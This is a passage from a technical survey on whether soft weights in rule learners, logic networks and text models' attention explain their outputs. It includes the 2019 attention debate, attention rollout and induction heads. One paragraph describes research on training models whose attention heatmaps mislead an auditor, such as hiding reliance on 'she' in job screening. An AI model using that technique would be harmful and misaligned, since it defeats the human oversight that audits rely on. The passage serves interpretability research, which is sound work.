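By Hits@1, the extracted rules still did better on UMLS than soft DRUM, which scored 66.0. But DRUM did better by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, scoring 0.80 against 0.67 for the extracted rules. Mean reciprocal rank can't be lower than Hits@1 if both come from the same rankings, because every first place contributes 1 to both averages. GLIDR's mean reciprocal rank is lower than its Hits@1 in all six comparisons, so the two measures probably treat ties or multiple correct answers differently. The drop from soft to extracted rules appears in both measures, so it is the safer result.

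The extracted version still uses fractional weights. The system adds up the scores of its eight rules for a relation, weighting each rule in proportion to how well it did on separate validation data. Because these weights reflect the performance of whole rules, they are closer to confidences than the attention weights that the extraction removed.

### ANDRE and its two kinds of attention

For each possible condition, ANDRE has softmax weights for including it, negating it and leaving it out. Sharifi and colleagues combine the three options with the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, so the soft value is not always an average over hard choices. If a condition is true and the weights are 0.55 for including it and 0.45 for leaving it out, either choice alone would give 1, but the soft model gives 0.55 + 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.75.

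The strength of ANDRE's entropy penalty grows during training so that the model can explore first. Another penalty, the digitization loss, pushes the expected number of conditions in which a variable appears towards an integer. It doesn't guarantee a choice by itself. If two conditions mention a variable and have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the expected number is exactly 1 and the penalty is zero, although the model hasn't settled on either condition. Sharifi and colleagues give this penalty very little influence, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.1 for entropy.

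After training, ANDRE takes the option with the highest weight if the entropy of the weights is below a threshold, and otherwise leaves the condition out. The threshold is 0.4 for ordinary data and 0.8 for noisy data. Weights of 0.55 for including a condition and 0.45 for negating it have an entropy of 0.69. The same weights therefore give a rule that contains the condition under the higher threshold and a rule that omits it under the lower one, even though omission had no weight.

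On ten classical tasks, including "grandparent" and "even", ANDRE's extracted rules were 100% accurate. In tests with deliberately wrong labels, ANDRE recovered 9 of 14 correct rules. A discrete program can be perfect on the clean tasks because they have exact logical definitions, so the results on them provide little evidence about data that no short set of rules fits.

ANDRE also uses attention to decide whether all the conditions of a rule hold. In logic with values between 0 and 1, one can take the lowest value among the conditions. Sharifi and colleagues approximate this minimum with a weighted average in which condition j, with the value Bⱼ, gets the weight

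exp(−20Bⱼ) / (the sum of the same expression over all conditions).

If one condition has a value of 0.9 and another has 0.6, the first gets a weight of 0.0025 and the second gets 0.9975. The weighted average is about 0.60, close to the smaller value, whereas multiplying the values would give 0.54. A similar softmax with the opposite sign approximates the maximum over several rules. Replacing both softmaxes with products lowered average accuracy from 0.92 to 0.76.

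These weights come from the truth values in the case at hand, not from a learned preference. If the next case had values of 0.3 and 0.8, almost all the weight would move to the first condition. A weight of 0.9975 therefore identifies the least satisfied condition and doesn't measure confidence in a rule. Two fully satisfied conditions get 0.5 each, even though neither is in doubt. Rounding these weights to 1 and 0 would turn the approximation into the exact minimum, but only the weights for including, negating and leaving out conditions select a rule.

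### Why minimum and maximum survive rounding

Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, which appeared at the KR conference in 2026, describe a system whose decisions stay the same after rounding. It extends ordinary logic with a choice operator. The formula [A, B] stands for "either the formula A or the formula B, to be learned". Each option has a weight, and the system computes

max(min(weight of A, value of A), min(weight of B, value of B)).

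The system uses Gödel logic, in which "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum, and "not" is 1 − x. Rounding replaces each choice with the option whose weight is above 0.5.

Suppose A has a weight of 0.55 and a value of 0.2, while B has a weight of 0.45 and a value of 0.9. The formula gives max(0.2, 0.45) = 0.45, which is below 0.5, so the prediction is "no". The rounded system keeps only A, which is false, so it also predicts "no". A weighted average would give 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.52, so rounding would change the prediction from "yes" to "no".

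If a formula combines values using only minimum, maximum and 1 − x, rounding before or after each step gives the same answer, however many steps the formula has. The minimum of two values is above 0.5 exactly when both are, just as "and" is true exactly when both parts are true. The maximum is above 0.5 exactly when at least one value is, and 1 − x moves a value from one side of 0.5 to the other. Multiplication lacks this property. If two conditions have values of 0.6 and 0.7, both round to 1 and the rounded rule gives "yes", but their product is 0.42, which rounds to "no". Their minimum is 0.6, which agrees with the rounded rule.

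The system also needs exactly one weight above 0.5 in each choice, which softmax doesn't ensure. Bizzaro and Daniele subtract the average of the two highest scores from every score, then apply a sigmoid, which turns positive numbers into weights above 0.5 and negative numbers into weights below 0.5. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shifted scores are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the weights are about 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. These weights add up to 1.18 rather than 1, so they are not proportions.

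Training is harder with minimum and maximum, because only one input determines the result and gradient descent easily gets stuck. The system therefore uses Daniele and van Krieken's Gödel trick, which helps the model get unstuck by adding Gumbel noise to the scores at every training step.

The guarantee covers yes-or-no decisions when any fractional inputs are rounded too, but not the values themselves. Scores of 0.55 and 0.9 both become 1 after rounding, so a system that has to rank candidates, as Neural LP does, would lose their order.

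Bizzaro and Daniele compared their system, Logic of Hypotheses, with MLLP, a network that uses products for its logical operations, on 12 tabular datasets. MLLP's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.87 to 0.84 after rounding, while Logic of Hypotheses stayed at 0.85. MLLP's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on chess positions but rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on bank marketing data.

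In another test, the models had to judge from nine images of handwritten digits whether X had won a game of tic-tac-toe. A logic gate network scored 0.96 in its soft form, but its extracted formula scored 0.37, slightly less than always giving the more common answer. The extracted formulas of Logic of Hypotheses scored 0.99, up from 0.97 or 0.95 depending on the form of the rules. These figures don't isolate the effect of rounding, because the formula test also replaced the image network's output with symbols. That probably explains why the scores went up for Logic of Hypotheses, which loses nothing in rounding.

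Learned logic can also be made readable without rounding. SATNet, which Wang, Donti and colleagues introduced in 2019, contains a softened solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical clauses as possible. It learns a matrix of real numbers instead of a list of clauses. If the matrix encoded ordinary clauses, each entry would show whether a variable appears in a clause, appears negated or is absent. The learned entries don't follow this pattern, so people couldn't read them directly as rules. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) translated the matrix into clauses that people can read, even though the clauses keep weights. On Sudoku and another task, an exact solver using these clauses found every solution, while SATNet itself often failed.

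### A small gap and the right choice

A model can lose nothing through rounding and still have poor formulas. Logic of Hypotheses has no gap between its soft and rounded versions at any point in training, even at the start, when its formulas are random. On chess positions it scored 0.69, while MLLP scored 0.74 even after losing nine points to rounding.

Gerlach therefore separates the discretisation gap from the discrete optimality gap, which is the difference between the rounded model's error and that of the best possible discrete model. Suppose the soft and rounded models both have an error of 0.30, and another choice of gates would have an error of 0.10. The discretisation gap is then zero and the discrete optimality gap is 0.20. Training may have missed the better choice, or even the best soft model may round to a worse one.

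Gerlach proves that the second problem can occur even if the soft model is the best possible one and every neuron's weights are arbitrarily close to one-hot. It can happen, for example, in a chain of 1,000 neurons where the first receives a 1. Each neuron has a weight of 0.999 on passing its input along and 0.001 on the gate that always outputs 0, so the soft output is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the correct answer is 1 in 37% of cases and nothing in the data predicts which cases, this is the best possible output, with a mean squared error of 0.23. Rounding makes every neuron pass its input along, so the output becomes 1 and the error rises to 0.63. Switching just one neuron to always output 0 would have given an error of 0.37.

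With only 12 such neurons in a row, the output would be 0.99 and the problem would nearly disappear, so the proof doesn't mean that ordinary networks fail this badly. But Gerlach's experiments on CIFAR-10 also found that concentrated weights are a poor guide to the effect of rounding. Gerlach rounded one neuron at a time and left the rest of the network soft. The entropy of a neuron's weights had little relation to how much the error changed. A better predictor was the slope of the error with respect to the neuron's output, multiplied by the change in output that rounding would cause. It was reliable for the gate with the highest weight, and often predicted even whether rounding would help or harm. It failed when Gerlach used it to search for the best of all the gates, because some of them change the output too much for a slope to predict the effect.

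A small gap supports the claim that the model doesn't need the exact proportions between its options for the task and data in the test. The rounded version is then enough for studying how well the model performs. But two models with equal accuracy can still make different predictions. If each is right in 90% of cases, they can disagree in up to 20% of them by making different mistakes. The theorem behind Logic of Hypotheses is stronger because it covers every decision.

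A small gap doesn't show that the discarded option was wrong either, because rounding also doesn't increase the error when the discarded rule always gives the same answers as the one that remains. A large gap counts against the relaxation reading of that model, but it doesn't show that the weights are confidences. In the chain of 1,000 neurons, rounding nearly triples the error, yet the weight of 0.001 on "always 0" doesn't measure how often that gate is right. The weight is 0.001 because that value brings the final output to 0.37, and a chain of 100 neurons would need a weight of about 0.01 to produce the same output.

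## Whether attention over words explains a text model's output

A text model's attention weights fall on the words of one particular text, rather than on parts of a program as in rule learners and logic gate networks. Researchers usually display them as a heatmap, a copy of the text with darker shading where the weight is higher. Readers tend to take the shaded words as the model's reasons, and to think, for example, that it called a review negative because of the word "waste". This is the confidence reading applied to words, and in 2019 three papers tested it on small text classifiers and came to different conclusions.

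### A classifier with one attention layer

The models in that dispute sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. A recurrent network typically reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each position, a vector that depends on the word there and on the words around it. The attention layer computes a score for every hidden state, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The final layer receives only the weighted sum of the hidden states. If there are two possible answers, the output is

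σ(θ · (a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ)),

where aₜ is the weight and hₜ the hidden state at position t, θ is a learned vector, and σ is the sigmoid function. In a review classifier, the output is the probability that the review is positive.

Position t therefore adds aₜ(θ · hₜ) to the number inside the sigmoid. The product θ · hₜ is the evidence at that position, and its sign matches the answer that the hidden state favours. The number inside the sigmoid is linear in the weights, so before the sigmoid is applied, the soft mixture equals an average over hard choices.

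A position's contribution to the sum depends on both its weight and the vector that the weight multiplies. The weights alone look like importance scores because every word has one, they add up to 1, and a weight of zero would remove a position's hidden state from the sum. But a small weight can contribute more than a large one if its vector is longer. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. Kobayashi and colleagues made this point about transformers in 2020 and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. In the classifier, direction also matters, because a vector at right angles to θ adds nothing to the evidence, whatever its length.

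A hidden state also contains information about more than one word. Suppose a review reads "what a waste of time", and the recurrent network spreads the negative sentiment so that the evidence is −4.6 at every position. The output is then 0.01 whatever the attention weights are, so a heatmap could highlight either "waste" or "of" for the same prediction.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its output, while a plausible one makes sense to people. If a model calls a short review negative because of its length, a heatmap that highlights "waste" is plausible but not faithful. A heatmap that highlights "of" could be faithful if the hidden state at that word holds the negative judgment, but few readers would find it convincing. An explanation can be faithful even if the model's answer is wrong.

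Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to state which of these qualities they are testing. They also consider all-or-nothing faithfulness an unrealistic standard and propose judging it by degree instead. A graded standard suits heatmaps better than the all-or-nothing definition that Tena Cucala and colleagues use for extracted rules.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

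Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions.

They tested whether attention weights agreed with two other measures. The gradient measure is the size of the slope of the output with respect to a word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

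The table gives average values for five of their tasks, with a range where the two classes differ. The simple model in the middle column has no recurrent network, so each hidden state depends on only one word.

| | Gradient, recurrent model | Gradient, simple model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
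| Hockey or baseball posts (20News) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Attention weights agree only modestly with either measure in the recurrent models, but much better with gradients in the simple model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the weaker agreement, because the attention layer weights hidden states that mix many words, while the heatmap shows the weights as if they belonged to single words. However, some of the agreement in the simple model is automatic, because each word affects only its own hidden state, so the gradient for a word contains its attention weight as a factor.

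The low values count against attention only to the extent that the other measures are reliable. Jain and Wallace point out that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, though they don't treat gradients as the truth. Other methods often disagree too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. That correlation isn't τ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They conclude that every such method depends on assumptions about what importance means. A low τ therefore shows that attention and gradients measure different things, but not which of them is closer to the model's reasons.

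### Different weights with the same output

The second property concerns how the output would have changed under different weights. Jain and Wallace held a trained model's hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many cases the output barely changed, even when one word had originally had a large share of the weight.

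Jain and Wallace then searched for the most different weights that would keep the output within 0.01 of the original, or within 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different positions. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the output. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports a similar result for hospital notes, where predictions changed little under different weights in a significant majority of cases.

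Alternative weights are easy to find because the average review has more weights than there are conditions on them. The average IMDb review has 179 words, and so 179 weights. If each hidden state contains 128 numbers, keeping the weighted sum unchanged puts 128 conditions on the weights, and keeping their total at 1 adds one more. That leaves at least 50 independent ways to shift the weights without changing anything the final layer receives. If only the final score has to stay the same, there are at least 177. In 2020, Brunner and colleagues studied how the output of a transformer can leave its attention weights undetermined.

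The one clear exception was that changing the weights did change the output when a model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in the record are strong signs of the disease, and the prediction depends on the hidden states at those words.

These experiments show that the weights behind a prediction aren't unique. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) reply in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If a review contains "boring" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative verdict, pointing to "boring" gives a true reason, though not the only one. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this possibility but would prefer a model that highlights every sufficient reason.

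Another objection is that no model ever produced the alternative weights. In a trained classifier, the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and both parts learned together. Jain and Wallace disconnected them and chose new weights separately for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's outputs while using different weights. For each text, the training loss was

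difference between the outputs − λ × difference between the weights,

where a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. The second model had to follow one set of learned parameters for all texts, so it had far less freedom than a search on each text alone.

On four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found imitations with an F1 score within 0.01 of the original model's, though their attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51 on average. But for the same divergence, the outputs usually changed more than in the earlier search, so that search had exaggerated how easily the weights can vary. On one IMDb review, the earlier search could move all the weight to a single arbitrary word, while the trained imitation kept several words above 0.1. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such models should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

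Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the ordinary model eight more times with different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary when nobody tries to change them. The weights stayed similar on the short film review sentences but varied a lot between runs for patients without diabetes. They argue that a very different set of weights is therefore unsurprising on the diabetes task. It also means that the pattern in a heatmap may be due only to the random starting values, as with two interchangeable rules in Neural LP.

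Someone could exploit this freedom on purpose. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi and colleagues train models to produce attention weights that can mislead an auditor. The weights aren't substituted afterwards, so the objection that no model produced them doesn't apply. Suppose a company wants to hide that its model for screening job applications uses the word "she". It can train the model to put almost no weight on that position, while the recurrent network carries the word's information to neighbouring hidden states. The auditor's heatmap then shows almost no weight on "she", although the decisions still depend on the word.

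### Deleting the highest weights

A set of weights can show what influenced the output even if it is one of many possible sets. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) test whether weights show this influence by setting a weight to zero, rescaling the others to add up to 1, and checking whether the model's decision changes. They don't change the text or the hidden states, so the test covers only the influence of hidden states on the output. They describe this as the lowest standard attention might have to meet.

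Serrano and Smith's classifiers chose among five or ten classes, such as the topic of a question or the number of stars in a review. In the main models, the last attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Across four datasets, in 8% to 12% of cases, deleting the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision but deleting a random one did not. The reverse was less common, as expected if higher weights mean more influence. However, in 84% to 90% of cases, neither deletion changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often each contain enough evidence for the decision.

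They therefore also deleted sentences or words one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should change the decision after few deletions. Deleting in order of attention weight often worked faster than deleting in random order. But ranking by the slope of the decision with respect to each weight, ignoring the size of the weight, worked far better. For ten of the 16 models that mix information between words, ranking by slope took fewer deletions than ranking by attention on more than half of the texts.

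A small example shows how the highest weight can mislead. Suppose a model with two classes gives three sentences the following weights and evidence, and a positive total means a positive verdict:

| Sentence | Weight | Evidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.30 |

The total is 0.4, so the verdict is positive. Deleting A, the sentence with the highest weight, raises the total to 0.6 after rescaling. Deleting B lowers it to about −0.29 and reverses the verdict. The slope of the total with respect to a sentence's weight is that sentence's evidence value, so ranking the sentences by slope puts B first. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and can't serve as the justification for a decision.

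Jain and Wallace consider hard or sparse attention a promising way to make heatmaps more trustworthy, because only the few inputs that the model selects are then responsible for its output. This works if the model selects words before it mixes them. If it selects hidden states after a recurrent network has mixed the words, a weight of exactly zero removes a position from the sum, but information from that word can still reach the output through the hidden states of neighbouring words. Meister and colleagues found in 2021 that sparse attention did not make it easier to identify the influential words.

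### Whether the weights are useful

Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the weights contain useful information about the words, which is a weaker requirement than uniqueness or influence. They first checked whether the model needed attention. A version with equal weights on every word scored 0.960 instead of 0.964 on one news task, and 0.934 instead of 0.942 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both tasks because they reasoned that weights a model doesn't need can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Jain and Wallace had found the lowest agreement between attention and gradients on the hockey and baseball posts, so that result is weak evidence against attention in models that use it.

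For the remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and gave it weights set in advance. If the recurrent model's weights pick out informative words, they should help this classifier too. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
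| Recurrent model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the imitation | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple classifier did better with the recurrent model's weights than with the weights it learned itself. So the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary, even though other weights would have given that model the same outputs. The gain is large on diabetes and small on the film review sentences, where equal weights worked almost as well.

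The weights from the imitation did much worse on three of the four tasks, and on both kinds of film review they were worse than equal weights. A likely reason is that the imitation can put its weight on a word like "was" and still get the review's verdict from the hidden state at that position, while the simple classifier has only the word itself to use. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the original weights capture something meaningful about the relation between words and predictions that an adversary can't easily reproduce.

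The imitations in this last test were more extreme than the best ones described earlier, because λ was 0.001 for every task. On diabetes, the imitation's F1 score had fallen to 0.690, so its weights came from a worse model. On the two film review tasks, the F1 score fell by at most 0.016, so the comparison there is fairer.

Useful weights can still be unfaithful. Suppose the recurrent model puts its highest weight on "waste", but the hidden states at all the other positions contain the same information. The weight would be a good guide for the simple classifier and would help a person find the telling word, but deleting that position would leave the recurrent model's output unchanged. The 2019 results are therefore compatible, although the papers' titles suggest otherwise. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the low agreement between attention and gradients, and concluded that the answer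 depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

### Following attention through a transformer

*Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) still called the use of attention for interpretation an open discussion. By then, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most text models, which made heatmaps harder to read. BERT, a transformer that many of these studies use, classifies a text from the final vector of a special marker at the beginning, which collects information from the words in each layer. The standard version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so the marker alone gives each word 144 weights. After the first layer, these weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several words.

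Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, follows the weights back through the layers. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices, much as Neural LP multiplies weights along a chain. Suppose that in the second of two layers, the marker puts 0.8 on position X and 0.2 on position Y. In the first layer, position X took 0.3 of its content from word X and 0.7 from word Y, while position Y took everything from word Y. Rollout then gives

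- word X: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- word Y: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76.

The second layer's attention weights alone would have pointed to word X. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, and rollout represents this by adding the identity matrix to each layer's attention weights.

Unlike the products in Neural LP, those in rollout are not exact coefficients in the model's output, because a transformer has nonlinear layers between its attention steps. Rollout also ignores the size of the vectors. It gives the same map for every class, so it can't separate the words that support a class from those that count against it.

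Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, try to improve rollout by filtering. They work with images, which are divided into patches that the transformer processes like the words of a text. They multiply each head's weights across the layers separately, instead of averaging the heads, and keep only the values at least a chosen number of standard deviations above that head's average. This prevents a head with nearly even weights from blurring the pattern of a more selective one.

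They tested the method on photographs of Mexican buildings. To measure plausibility, they compared its maps with records of where people had looked. The correlation rose from 0.410 for rollout to 0.450. To measure faithfulness, they removed patches in order of importance and computed the area under the curve of the model's output, where lower is better. The area fell from 0.345 to 0.323. Both gains are small compared with the standard deviations of about 0.17. When they also multiplied the weights by gradients for the class in question, the correlation rose to 0.489 and the area fell to 0.282.

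### Attention multiplied by gradients

Multiplying attention by gradients makes sense in the simple classifier, too. In the example with three sentences, the gradient for each weight is the evidence, so weight times gradient gives exactly the contributions of 0.10, 0.60 and −0.30. The product corrects for small vectors and for vectors that point in an irrelevant direction. In a transformer, the product only approximates the contributions, because the gradient changes as the weights change.

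Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, measured how much this helps on BERT. They multiply each attention weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight, replace negative slopes with zero, and average over all layers and heads. A word's score is the resulting average for the attention from the marker to that word. They present this score as a Shapley value, a way to divide a joint result fairly among the players of a game. But they define the value of a group of words as the sum of the words' scores, so the Shapley calculation returns those same scores, up to a constant factor.

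The researchers then masked the words with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output for the class falls without those words, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The last row shows SHAP, a widely used method that ignores attention and runs the model many times with different words hidden.

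| | SST-2, compr. | IMDb, compr. | AG News, compr. | SST-2, suff. | IMDb, suff. | AG News, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.296 |
| Attention alone | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 | 0.221 | 0.237 | 0.208 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.160 |

Attention alone is clearly better than random on every dataset, which supports Serrano and Smith's description of it as noisy but informative. Combining it with gradients raises comprehensiveness by another 66% to 77%. The combined method is about as good as SHAP on SST-2. On IMDb it has higher comprehensiveness, but SHAP is better on sufficiency, and on AG News SHAP is better on both. The combined method is faster than SHAP because it needs only one run through the model and one gradient calculation.

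Most of the added information comes from the slopes, which depend on everything that happens after the attention step, so the improvement doesn't mean that attention weights explain the output by themselves. Eggen and colleagues write that attention weights don't directly determine the output, and they expected the weights alone to do worse on tests of this kind. Masking also produces texts unlike those the model has learned from, so the unfamiliar input may cause some of the measured drop.

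### Training a network to produce explanations

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) replaces fixed formulas with a small trained network called ExpNet. For each word, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one from the marker to the word and one from the word to the marker in each of the 12 heads. From these it learns to predict whether a person would mark the word as a reason for the classification. The three tasks were judging film reviews (SST-2), finding ungrammatical sentences (CoLA) and recognizing hate speech (HateXplain). Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third. People had marked the words in the test data, but the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had marked most of the training data for SST-2 and CoLA.

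The F1 scores measure how well each method's marked words match those that people marked:

| | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Best of 12 existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scores 14%, 31% and 19% higher than the best existing method. The largest gain, on CoLA, is the least convincing, because random marking beats all 12 existing methods there. ExpNet beats random marking on that task by 0.081, which is about the margin of error Mihaila gives for ExpNet's score. Rollout does worse than the last layer's attention on all three tasks, and much worse than chance on SST-2, so following the weights through more layers doesn't necessarily bring them closer to human judgment.

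Some of the gain may also come from the scoring. The existing methods had to mark a fixed number of words on each task, such as three on SST-2, while ExpNet could mark any number. In a comparison of how well the methods rank words, without a cutoff, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain.

These scores measure plausibility. ExpNet learns from human markings and only from texts that BERT classified correctly, so its training doesn't reward it for detecting when BERT had a bad reason. If BERT recognized hate speech by some irrelevant feature of a message, ExpNet could still highlight the insult, and a person checking the model would find the explanation convincing. Mihaila prefers human agreement as a standard because tests that delete words also have problems. For example, a model can compensate for a missing word by using another. That is a reason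 to distrust deletion tests, but agreement with people still isn't evidence of how BERT works.

### A current example from a language model

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, while today's best-known text models write text. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a language model that is told not to use a certain word and sometimes uses it anyway. It compares the attention weights at the moment of choice in failures and successes. In the cases where most failures occurred, the model paid about as much attention to "Do not" when it failed as when it succeeded, with an average weight of 0.006 in both. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

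So the weights don't explain why the model obeyed in one case and not in the other. *Semantic Gravity Wells* describes attention weights as a routing signal, which shows where information can flow but not how the model uses it. However, the figures are averages over all heads and layers, which could easily hide a difference in one or two heads.

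## Transformer attention heads as discrete selectors

Some heads in a language model put nearly all their weight on one earlier word and follow the same rule in every text, such as "find the previous occurrence of this word and copy what came after it". Averaging over all the heads can hide this pattern. The soft weights of such a head approximate a discrete choice even without rounding, as the relaxation reading assumes. How close they come depends on the head, the task and the length of the text.

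### Queries, keys and values

A transformer keeps a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in its input. In language models like GPT-2, this vector starts as the sum of one vector for the token and another for its position. An attention head uses these vectors to compute a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position it may draw on. It computes softmax weights from the query and keys, then adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position's vector. In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

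The query and the keys determine how much weight the head gives each position, and the values determine what it copies. Suppose the query is (3, 0) and three positions have the keys (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Without the constant divisor, the scores are 6, 0 and 3, and the weights are about 0.95, 0.002 and 0.05. With these weights, the head adds about (9.5, 0) from the first position if that position's value is (10, 0), and nothing if it is (0, 0).

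### Induction heads

The best-known example of a head that follows a discrete rule is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together to continue a pattern. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the two heads make "Lovelace" more likely as the next word.

The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Lovelace" also contains the information that it came after "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it.

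To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues give the model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Because the tokens are random, word patterns from the training data don't help the model predict the repetition. An induction head must attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise that token's score as the next token. The attention weights only show whether a head meets the first requirement, so they can't identify an induction head on their own.

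Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measure by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational, and the researchers call their case preliminary.

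*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a removal test on somewhat larger language models, using artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance performance without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

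The rule "find the previous occurrence" is a simplification. Olsson and colleagues propose that some heads also match tokens that are only similar, so a line such as "Monday: closed" could help predict what follows "Tuesday:". A word may also have occurred more than once. If "New" came before "York" twice and before "Zealand" once, a hard choice would copy the word after only one of the three occurrences. Equal soft weights on all three would combine "York" and "Zealand" two to one, which may be a better basis for a prediction.

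### Heads trained to make hard choices

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces a transformer whose heads must follow discrete rules, rather than looking for such rules in ordinary heads. Each head reads one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A table gives the matching key for each possible query. The head attends to the nearest match, or to the first token if there is none. A second kind of head counts the matches.

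Gumbel-softmax keeps these choices soft during training, while the temperature gradually falls. After training, Friedman and colleagues take the most likely option for each choice and convert the model into a Python program.

In one test, the input was a series of alternating letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a", and the model had to give the number that had followed the final letter earlier in the series. With two layers of one head each, it learned an induction head and answered every test question correctly. The code for the second head contains rules such as "if the token is *a*, attend where the first head's output is *a*".

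The best programs scored above 99% on five of seven tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On the other two, they scored 98.4% for counting and 75.7% for ranking tokens by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and larger vocabularies. But the program did better at recognizing names in news articles, with an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer that Friedman and colleagues trained for the task.

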